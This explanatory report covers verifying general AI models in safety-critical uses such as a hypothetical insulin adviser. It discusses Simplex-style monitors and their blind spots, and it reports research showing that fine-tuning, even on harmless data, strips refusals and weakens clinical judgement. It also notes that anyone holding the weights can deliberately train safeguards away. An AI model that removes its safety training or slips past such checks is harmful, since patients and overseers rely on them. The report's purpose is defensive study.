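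MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds a proposal for staged authorisation, which the agency compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on its performance. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

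HTN's account gives the developer of a foundation model no separate role. If the manufacturer of the insulin adviser rents its model from another company, the contract with the hospital can bind the manufacturer to controls that only the developer can keep in place, so the manufacturer would need a matching contract with the developer. Hospitals may also struggle to do their share. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, called the health service's capacity to implement and monitor AI "the real test".

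### When the model changes

Suppose the insulin adviser passes its tests in March and the developer updates the model in June. The developer's evidence and the product maker's evidence are now both out of date, although the product maker changed nothing. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under US quality rules a design change after release triggers new verification, whereas a generative AI product may drift without any distinct modification. The product maker may therefore not know that it has something to verify.

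Version pinning keeps an update from reaching the product. The developer keeps each version available under a fixed name, and the product always requests the same one. A utility that runs a downloaded model on its own server can keep this protection for as long as it likes, but a utility that uses an API loses it when the developer retires the version.

Pinning the weights may not be enough. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier changed which model answered some questions, and a contract that promised only the same weights would have allowed the update. The product maker would also need to pin the filters, any hidden instructions and the rules for switching between models.

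A product pinned to an older model version also misses improvements, such as GPT-6 Astra's stronger resistance to prompt injection. The product maker has to weigh a known fault against faults the new version might introduce, and it can only do that by testing the new version.

Notice periods provide time for those tests. Hall Render advises companies to check that their contracts cover versions, update notices, audit rights and contingency plans. The notice needs to last at least as long as the retesting. If the two companies divided the work as in the earlier calculation, eight clinicians, rather than the 625 needed for the full test, could judge the developer's 37,000 cases in the ten weeks or so between versions. The product maker would still have to repeat its own tests, including those with patients, because the new model may ask patients different questions. Some changes allow no notice.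 Customers who lost Fable 5 after the export-control directive in June needed a second model that they had already tested.

The FDA's discussion paper treats pre-release tests as a baseline, which a device maker can run again after a change to compare the results. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also describes plans that may let a maker agree on some anticipated changes in advance, without a new application. But the maker would have to describe an update that another company hasn't designed yet. A plan could instead specify the tests that any new version must pass. The UK Commission likewise wants the MHRA to create ways to authorise changes before they happen.

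A product maker can't rely entirely on its model provider to announce changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud provider that changed a model without warning. Such a test is slow to detect small increases in risk. Suppose an unannounced update raises the adviser's rate of harmful doses to 1 in 10,000. A nightly run of 1,000 new cases has only about a 10% chance of including a harmful dose, and it takes 30 nights to reach 95%. By then, at 1,000 answers a day, about three patients would have received a harmful dose. Clinicians would also need 83 hours to judge each night's answers, so another AI model would probably have to do most of the marking.

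Nightly tests are better at detecting changes. If the product maker asks the model the same questions every night and compares the answers with stored ones, differences in wording or typical doses may reveal a new version at once, even if none of the answers is harmful. The comparison doesn't show whether the new version is worse, but it gives the product maker a reason to pause the adviser and call the developer.

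### Duties that each side leaves to the other

Critics can fairly object that dividing the work leaves gaps, and the forgotten injection could easily be missed as a result. The developer may assume the product supplies a complete history, while the product maker assumes the model will ask about anything missing. Both can test their own part thoroughly without anyone testing the conversation in which the patient leaves the injection out.

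*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (Robertson and Cohen, 2026) reports that in US healthcare it is already unclear who should set the rules for clinical AI, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. It describes guidance in which the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals validate models on their own patients' data. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience this doesn't always happen.

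Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, observe that companies building on other companies' models lack a process for measuring the security risks they inherit from outside datasets and pretrained models. They propose that each such company write down and justify its security assumptions about every component, even those it can't see inside. The same practice would help with safety. The model developer's list would include "the input contains all recent injections", and the product maker's would include "the model asks about recent injections". Anyone who compared the two lists would see, before a patient was harmed, that each company was relying on the other to make sure this information was provided.

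No pair of lists will be complete, so someone also has to be responsible for whatever they leave out. A carmaker is responsible for the finished car, and the FDA and the EU's high-risk rules put the equivalent duty on the provider of the finished device or system. But that duty doesn't give the provider the means to act. The developer still has to test for and report the hazards that only it can detect. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk require this only for large-scale harms.

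Dividing the work does not cover some uses, because they involve no product maker. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water. At 26 of them, interviewees described unapproved use of public AI tools as common. They also saw a risk in AI features embedded in products, which can add abilities that nobody at the organisation has assessed. The researchers found no major incidents and no unapproved use in safety-critical control, although managers may not know everything their staff do. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use attributed this to blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

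## The case for keeping general models out of critical functions, or confining them

Verifying the model, verifying each use and dividing the work all allow a general model to be used in a critical function once there is enough evidence. Some safety engineers doubt that anyone can gather enough, and would use simpler systems instead. Others would use the model but have a component simple enough to check completely override it when necessary.

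### Why some engineers would exclude general models

Dobbe (2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and surroundings. A component by itself can be reliable, but it is neither safe nor unsafe. For example, airlines fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots train for sudden changes and fresh measurements correct the forecast. A highly accurate face-recognition system can still do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

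The argument so far supports verifying each use. Dobbe goes further, drawing on the "curse of flexibility", an idea associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such limit, so designers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do or should never do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because its uses are open-ended and even its developers understand little of its inner workings. For many critical settings, a simpler model or another solution that engineers can analyse may be the more logical choice.

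Dobbe argues from the history of software and doesn't compare general models with simpler ones on any task. The weather example also suggests that a hospital could rely on an imperfect model, as airlines rely on imperfect forecasts, provided that something else stops the model's errors from reaching patients. Dobbe accepts this possibility but would reconsider using the model at all where nobody can design such a safeguard.

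A second objection concerns the evidence developers offer. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering without its thresholds. In older industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The acceptable level of risk is set beforehand. For example, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. AI developers have used the same term for claims such as "a model will not 'cause large-scale catastrophe'", without giving a number or defining catastrophe.

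"Red-teaming" has also changed its meaning. In computer security it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it usually means trying to get a model to give harmful answers, which doesn't measure how often the model fails in any particular use.

Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military systems, and they want democratic bodies, not developers, to set the thresholds. They would allow foundation models that met the same thresholds as any other critical system, but this requirement would probably keep most of them out for now. The insulin adviser's limit of one harmful dose in a million answers is the kind of threshold they have in mind, although the figure is invented.

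### How confinement works

A confined model may propose an action, but a simpler component decides whether the system carries it out. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a research agenda for building drones, vehicles and robots this way. They see little point in trying to prove a whole foundation model correct, because it is too large and its behaviour too open-ended. They argue that engineers should instead concentrate on the parts whose correct behaviour can be stated precisely, such as the rules for permitted actions and the program that enforces them.

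While the machine is running, the agenda relies on an established design called Simplex. In a drone that has to choose a landing site, it might work as follows:

1. An advanced controller, which may include a foundation model, proposes a site.
2. A monitor checks the proposal against fixed conditions, such as a minimum distance from people.
3. If the proposal fails, the system blocks it or hands control to a second, safe controller.
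4. The safe controller, which engineers have verified, makes the drone hover or abandon the landing.

The safe controller can be much worse at flying than the advanced one, since it only has to keep the drone out of danger. Zheng and colleagues call this separating capability from authority. They apply the same principle to design work, where a model can write a program or a proof and an independent checker tests it. Engineers then need to trust only the checker.

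If the software that interprets the camera images misses a person, the monitor's minimum-distance rule will approve a dangerous site. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify the step that turns images into a list of objects, but how to do this remains an open research problem.

An insulin adviser also has no equivalent of hovering, because refusing to give a dose can let the patient's glucose climb dangerously. The product might fall back on the last dose a clinician confirmed and tell the patient to call the clinic, but someone would have to show that this is safe too.

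### What a 99% check is worth

In the earlier calculation, a check that stops 99% of harmful doses allowed the model to fail once in 10,000 answers and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000,000. If engineers have already established that the check stops 99%, the model needs only about 30,000 trials without a failure. A check that stopped 99.9% would reduce that to about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the check is equally good at stopping every kind of harmful dose the model proposes. It won't be if the same missing fact misleads both. A forgotten injection, for example, is missing from the model's input and the check's alike. Let s be the share of the model's harmful doses that the check has no way of detecting, and suppose it stops 99% of the rest. The share that gets through is

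s + 0.01(1 − s).

| Share of harmful doses the check can't detect | Share that gets through | Harmful doses per million answers, if the model proposes 100 | Failure-free trials needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 60,000 |
| 10% | 11% | 11 | 330,000 |
| 50% | 51% | 51 | 1.5 million |

Even a 1% share doubles the risk. Giving the check another source of information, such as a connected insulin pen, helps with these doses, but making the check stricter doesn't.

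Someone also has to verify the check. If the check is another language model, testing it would take hundreds of examples of harmful doses, but a fixed rule is easier to verify. Suppose the rule compares the proposed dose with the previous dose and the doctor's maximum, each a whole number from 1 to 200. A computer can try all 8 million combinations, which would prove that the program follows its rule. It wouldn't show whether the rule stops 99% of harmful doses, which is a medical question.

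### UpDoc

UpDoc, the insulin app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, does not let its conversational service set the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes one service for conversation and another for clinical functions. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients can report readings, meals, symptoms and injections by voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.

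The FDA's summary, published with its clearance letter, describes further limits. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time, although the clinician can set a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc performed no clinical testing for this clearance. The company relied on software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and on the app's similarity to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes that requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

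Neither FDA document mentions a language model, but the company announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for software with patient-facing language models. The law firm McGuireWoods connects the announcement to the December clearance, but Innolitics cautions that it might refer to a newer device.

If the language model only handles conversation, it can't invent a dose, but it can pass a wrong fact to the calculator. Innolitics considers this the most serious remaining risk from the model. Suppose a patient says her glucose is "one fifteen", which is within a typical target range, and the app records 150, which is above it. The calculator, though working correctly, may then raise her dose. The 20% limit would keep a single increase from taking a 40-unit dose above 48 units, but four 20% increases in a row would more than double the dose unless the clinician's maximum stopped the rise first.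 A Bluetooth glucose meter avoids misheard readings, but patients still have to report their meals and symptoms. The public FDA documents give no error rate for recording what patients say.

### Evidence from industrial control

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested confined general models in a simulated chemical plant. Control loops keep such a plant steady in normal conditions. When a disturbance is too large for them, human operators usually have to find and correct the cause before automatic interlocks shut the plant down. Alhazmi gave this job to models that had not been trained for it. They could adjust targets within limits, switch on ready-made protective controls, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown, but they could not move valves directly. A separate program checked each proposal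 against fixed limits and, for the more complex changes, simulated the next six hours.

The study used 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise.

| Control above the basic loops | Runs within all safety limits, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Advanced control designed by experts | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| The same model with all checks removed | 39 |
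| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |

This result is strong for the models, but it is weak evidence for the checks because Claude Sonnet-5 did equally well without them, leaving them almost nothing to catch. A fixed table of rules also kept the plant within its limits. The model's advantage was in diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 runs where basic control failed, while the rule table did so in 2. The sample is also so small that even 39 clean runs out of 39 are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%, and Alhazmi claims no safety integrity level.

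In one of the three failures, GLM-5.2 misjudged a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and its corrections drained a vessel until an interlock shut the plant down. Each of these corrections had passed the checks, which evaluated one action at a time and so missed the danger in the sequence. The model and the checking program also relied on the same simulator, which had no information about the true disturbance, so both could make the same mistake. The experiment left the interlocks, the older and simpler form of confinement, in place, and they worked in all three cases.

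A check also needs information about the machine's state. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types a command to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute. The command is safe if the light curtain, a protective beam, is clear, and unsafe if someone is blocking it. The researchers paired each of 15 commands with two machine states that required opposite answers, and counted a pair as correct only if a model got both right.

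Without the machine's state, none of the four small open models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even with the safety rules. With both the rules and the state, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. Larger models would probably do better, but no model can work out from the command alone whether the beam is clear. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the 28 commands in a group designed to test interlocks. A simple program that applied the rules to the machine's state got all 15 pairs right, partly because the same rules defined the correct answers. The researchers never ran the commands on real or simulated equipment. They conclude that the final check must compare the proposed action with the rules and with trusted, current readings from the machine.

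Research on buildings suggests that general models are rarely ready to control equipment, even where the danger is lower. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning published up to March 2026. Neubauer and colleagues judged none ready for industry to adopt, three suitable for near-term trials and 63 suitable only for research. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use. The ratings partly reflect a shortage of field tests, and newer models may perform better. Neubauer and colleagues favour conventional methods for fast control, and would use language models to tidy sensor names, answer operators' questions from manuals and explain what a physics-based controller is doing.

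### What exclusion costs

Keeping a general model out of a critical function is harmful if the model would have done better than whatever is used instead. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers about dosage now leads to a patient receiving a harmful dose, and a general model would cut this to 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 answers a day, holding the model back until it was shown to achieve a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would mean about 33 extra harmful doses for each year of waiting.

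Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold, partly because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to distrust an average taken from ordinary cases. But excluding a model still harms patients who would have been safer with it, and a regulator should at least estimate that harm first.

So far there is little evidence that general models do better in critical functions. Alhazmi's models matched a control system that experts had designed for the plant, which could matter for plants that can't afford one. But the study didn't compare the models with human operators, and it left out the cost of engineering the limits and checks around them. In diabetes care, Digital Health Insights cites a trial published in 2023 in which patients using a voice-based predecessor of UpDoc reached their best insulin dose sooner and kept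 to their treatment better than patients under standard care. According to Innolitics, that trial ended in December 2022, so the system probably didn't depend on a language model like today's. The result suggests that a narrower system can provide much of the benefit.

Keeping general models out of approved products doesn't stop patients from asking a public chatbot about their health, which tens of millions of people already do every day. A product that confines the model may be safer than a public chatbot, even if it falls short of an ideal threshold.

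### Advice with no simple output to check

Confinement suits outputs such as doses and machine settings, which a program can compare with a limit. But much of what people want from general models is advice in ordinary sentences. Zheng and colleagues propose independent checks only where someone can formally specify what counts as correct, and nobody can do that for every answer to "Should I go to hospital tonight?"

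Innolitics reports that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggested comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians. A panel can judge a sample of answers during testing, but it can't approve each one before the patient reads it. A second language model could check every answer in time, but different models often make the same mistakes, so multiplying their error rates would understate the chance that both are wrong.

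Designers can sometimes check part of what a model writes. If a model summarises alarms in a power plant, an ordinary program can compare the summary with the alarm log and catch any alarm the summary omits. But the program would have difficulty detecting whether the summary played down the one alarm that mattered.

Free text can also bypass a check on numbers. Suppose the verified calculator shows 20 units, and the patient asks whether she should take more after a large dinner. If the model replies that a few extra units would be fine, it has suggested a dose that didn't come from the calculator. The product maker could forbid the model to discuss doses, but enforcing that rule would again require judging free text. Restricting the model to replies that clinicians have written in advance would prevent this, but would remove most of the flexibility that made a general model attractive.

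## Whether fine-tuning undoes what the developer verified

Test results apply to one set of weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on past clinic conversations to make a better insulin adviser. The developer's evidence about harmful doses, refusals and prompt injection is then about a model the company no longer uses.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer with care. Concern about this dates from 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The data contained nothing harmful, but both models then gave more harmful responses on average, according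 to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

### Why harmless data can weaken safety training

Several of the studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes a layer's original weights W and trains a small correction, so that the layer uses

W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Even a correction this small can change whether a model refuses a request, so the size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect.

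One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first words of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing little else. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers that go straight to the point makes direct openings more likely for every request, including harmful ones. Safety training has taught the model little that would make it stop after such an opening.

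Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned Llama 3 on data that included a few safety examples, which pair harmful requests with answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 7.5% of harmful requests when the examples were chosen at random from a collection called Aegis, and to 54% when the longest examples were chosen. They suggest that this happened because long answers add many words without making the opening refusal any stronger. But the longest answers may also have been the ones that didn't refuse.

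Another explanation is that safety training weakens more during fine-tuning when its examples resemble the fine-tuning data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, gave Llama 2 their own safety training. They made three versions, each trained on 5,000 safety examples that were either similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it, or chosen at random. All three began with a harmfulness score of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score was 44.7% for the version trained on similar examples and 39.7% for the one trained on dissimilar examples.

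Overlap therefore made a 5-point difference, while fine-tuning added more than 30 points to every version. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worse than either of the others. Overlap seems to be a small part of the explanation. A product maker can check for it only if the developer shares its safety data, but a developer that hosts the fine-tuning could check for it directly.

The model may also forget its safety training as it learns new material. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then fine-tuning it on those answers. The training procedure was the usual one, but the model had little new to learn. It became only slightly more harmful than the original, and remained far less harmful than versions trained on the datasets' own answers. This suggests that most of the increase in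 harmfulness comes from learning new content, which is usually the reason for fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about where in a model's weights the effects of safety training lie. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that found them concentrated in a small part of the weights, which new training can overwrite, and others that found no clean separation between safety and ability. This matters because several repairs try to protect or restore that small part.

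Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards on purpose, by cheaply training it to stop refusing. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can screen customers' data for harmful examples, but Fraser and colleagues point out that harmless-looking data can weaken refusals too. The maker of an insulin adviser has no reason to remove safeguards, but a developer can't promise that the refusals it measured will remain in copies it doesn't control.

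### How far refusals fall

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, then gave each version 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In all four combinations, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original.

The increase depended partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through Dolly, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when they retested the same trained model, because models choose their words partly at random. This variation was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A researcher who trains one model and tests it once could easily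 mistake a chance result for a successful repair.

Seth and colleagues covered more models and subjects. They work at Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for SafeTune, the repair software they describe. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in this average, in percentage points, for the 16 pairs of model and subject.

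| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 pairs. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes of a few points may be noise, but most of the falls are much larger. The subject of the training data alone is a poor predictor of the effect. Training on code lowered refusals by 64.5 points in one model and by almost nothing in another, so a product maker can't infer the effect on its own model from someone else's result.

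In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested published medical models with 2,345 conversations in Japanese. Each conversation started with a harmless question and moved over three turns towards a request that would breach the Japan Medical Association's guidelines. Two other language models scored the replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and its medical version, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 6.40, and its medical version scored 4.85.

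The larger model lost more, so size gave no protection here, though two pairs are too few to establish a pattern. Neither original model was especially safe. Claude Opus 4.1, which Liu and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, stayed above 9 throughout.

### Medical models that stayed fairly safe

Fine-tuning on medical data doesn't always do this much damage. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 high-risk medical requests on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and had another language model judge the answers. Four of the medical models compare with their general counterparts as follows.

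| General model | Unsafe answers | Medical version | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% |

The first medical version gave three times as many unsafe answers as its general counterpart, but its rate was still close to the 4.1% that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5. The Aloe version of Qwen was barely worse than the general model. So how a model is fine-tuned seems to matter at least as much as the subject. A small test could easily miss the increase in the first medical version. In 100 requests, a tester would expect about two unsafe answers from the general model and five from the medical one, and that difference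 could well be chance.

Another weakness of comparing published models is that the medical model may not have been fine-tuned from the safety-trained version. If the team started from the raw model, before any safety training, there were no refusals for fine-tuning to remove, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found that medical fine-tuning had no clear overall effect on safety. They gave 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, to models controlling a simulated hospital robot, and compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models committed fewer violations. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM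 and the Aloe models did worse than their counterparts, while the UltraMedical models did better. The small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, did worse, and the large version did better.

UltraMedical was therefore safer than its counterpart at controlling a robot but far less safe at answering medical questions. One possible reason is that the general Llama models refused few requests in the robot test to begin with, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. Every model in the Llama family violated medical ethics in more than 60% of cases in that test. The robot takes its commands as structured data, and Nakao and Takemoto suggest that refusals learned in ordinary conversation may not carry over to that format. A product maker whose model sends commands to a device should test refusals in the format the device uses.

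### Accidents by ordinary users

Zhang and colleagues dispute the conclusion of some earlier work on fine-tuning for narrow tasks that well-meaning users are unlikely to create a harmful model by accident. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including maths, translation and medical exam questions, at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

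The higher rate did much more damage in most cases. It also usually made the model better at its task, so a company that chose its settings for accuracy alone would tend to pick the more harmful rate. Mistral-7B, which started with the weakest safeguards, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier work looked reassuring because it used safer models and lower rates. Both results could be right, since a cautious company that starts with a safer model may do little harm, but it would still have to test its model to find out.

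### How the test can change the answer

A later study from the National Research Council of Canada, where Fraser and colleagues did their work, had more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as school maths and science questions. They then asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks.

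Safety usually got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. After five passes, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B improved on some tasks. It originally gave harmful answers to 27% of the questions, compared with 8.5% for the version with the best maths score.

The choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. Results also differed for Seth and colleagues' medical version of the same model, which refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

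The results also depended on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one judge that looked for harmful content and another that checked whether the model had fulfilled the request. Their verdicts can differ because a model may answer an unsafe question with a harmless explanation. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

Some answers counted as harmful were meaningless. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often answered safety questions with a single letter. The screening model Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these letters as unsafe, and Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose to 48.7%. A model that answers this way is useless for conversation, but a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm.

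Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the other model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Incoherent text usually has high perplexity, so a high figure warns the tester to read the answers before trusting the judge.

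Nonsense can't explain all of the damage, however. Li and colleagues' judge found concrete, usable harmful guidance in 47.5% of UltraMedical's answers.

### Lost refusals and worse clinical judgement

Most of these studies test whether a model still declines harmful requests, but the insulin adviser's patients mostly need a correct dose. Fine-tuning can damage either ability without damaging the other.

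Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, falling from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

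Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested judgement instead in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, comparing Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical conversations and exam questions. They gave each model 40 cases in two versions, one tidy and one in which the patient contradicted the evidence. In one case, a patient with diabetes insists that his blood sugar has never been high, but mentions blurred vision, itching and waking up hungry at night.

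The original model abandoned its judgement in 9 of the 33 cases it had first got right, and the medical version did so in 14 of 28. The medical version was also less consistent when the researchers changed details such as the patient's sex, age or home but kept the clinical facts the same. The information it extracted differed noticeably in 13 of 40 pairs, against 6 for the original. The medical version did slightly better than the original with emotional language, but both models extracted almost nothing useful from those cases.

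These numbers are small. If the two models were equally stable, a gap as wide as 9 of 33 versus 14 of 28 would appear by chance about one time in ten. GPT-5 also gave way in 9 of 33 cases, so the problem isn't specific to fine-tuned models. The result is still a good reason to test the insulin adviser with patients whose account conflicts with their glucose readings, because an adviser that relies on the patient's account over the meter could leave a dangerous dose unchanged.

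Fine-tuning can also make a model lose safeguards specific to one field while barely changing its results on general tests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of responses that justified a decision by a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The percentages would fit a test of just 24 prompts, so the estimates are rough. The model had refused only 8.3% of these prompts before fine-tuning, so much of the weakness was already there.

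How much each kind of damage matters depends on the product. Nurses seldom ask a dosing tool about poisons, so it may do little harm if the tool stops refusing harmful requests, but worse judgement could affect patients every day. A public health chatbot needs good judgement and must still refuse harmful requests.

### What repairs achieve and cost

The simplest fix is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 ordinary ones, trying two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, as sources. The table shows how often Llama 3 then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks.

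| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Chosen at random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made the model much worse than adding none. Zhang and colleagues blame poor examples in that collection. Their own method, DataRx, looks for examples that would teach the model something it lacks. It first gives each pair d of a question and an answer a refusal score,

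s(d) = cos(h(d), R) − cos(h(d), C).

Here h(d) is the model's internal representation of the pair, R is the average representation of known refusals, C is the average representation of answers that comply with harmful requests, and the cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. DataRx averages this score over the model's layers. It then has the model answer each harmful question and subtracts that answer's score from the score of the safe answer in the collection. A large difference means the model currently fails on the question, so DataRx selects the examples with the largest differences.

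The mixing usually changed task accuracy by about 2% or less, but as safety improved, the models generally refused more harmless requests. How well the mixing restored safety also depended on the starting model. Even with DataRx, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful requests when the mixed-in examples came from BeaverTails and 30% when they came from Aegis.

Hsiung and colleagues tested two other ways of adding safety data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the harmfulness score of their Llama 2 version with the most safety training from 3.3% to 32.3%. When safety examples made up 3% of the data, the score rose only to 21.7%. The second method, which ties safe behaviour to a secret phrase that the operator later adds to every prompt, kept the score at 3.7%.

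Other repairs edit the weights after fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues applied one, SafeMerge, to their medical model in about four seconds. The model's exam score recovered fully, and its HarmBench refusal rate rose from 57.5% to 72.0%, still well below the original 87.0%. A different edit, applied at full strength, did more damage than the fine-tuning had, cutting the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

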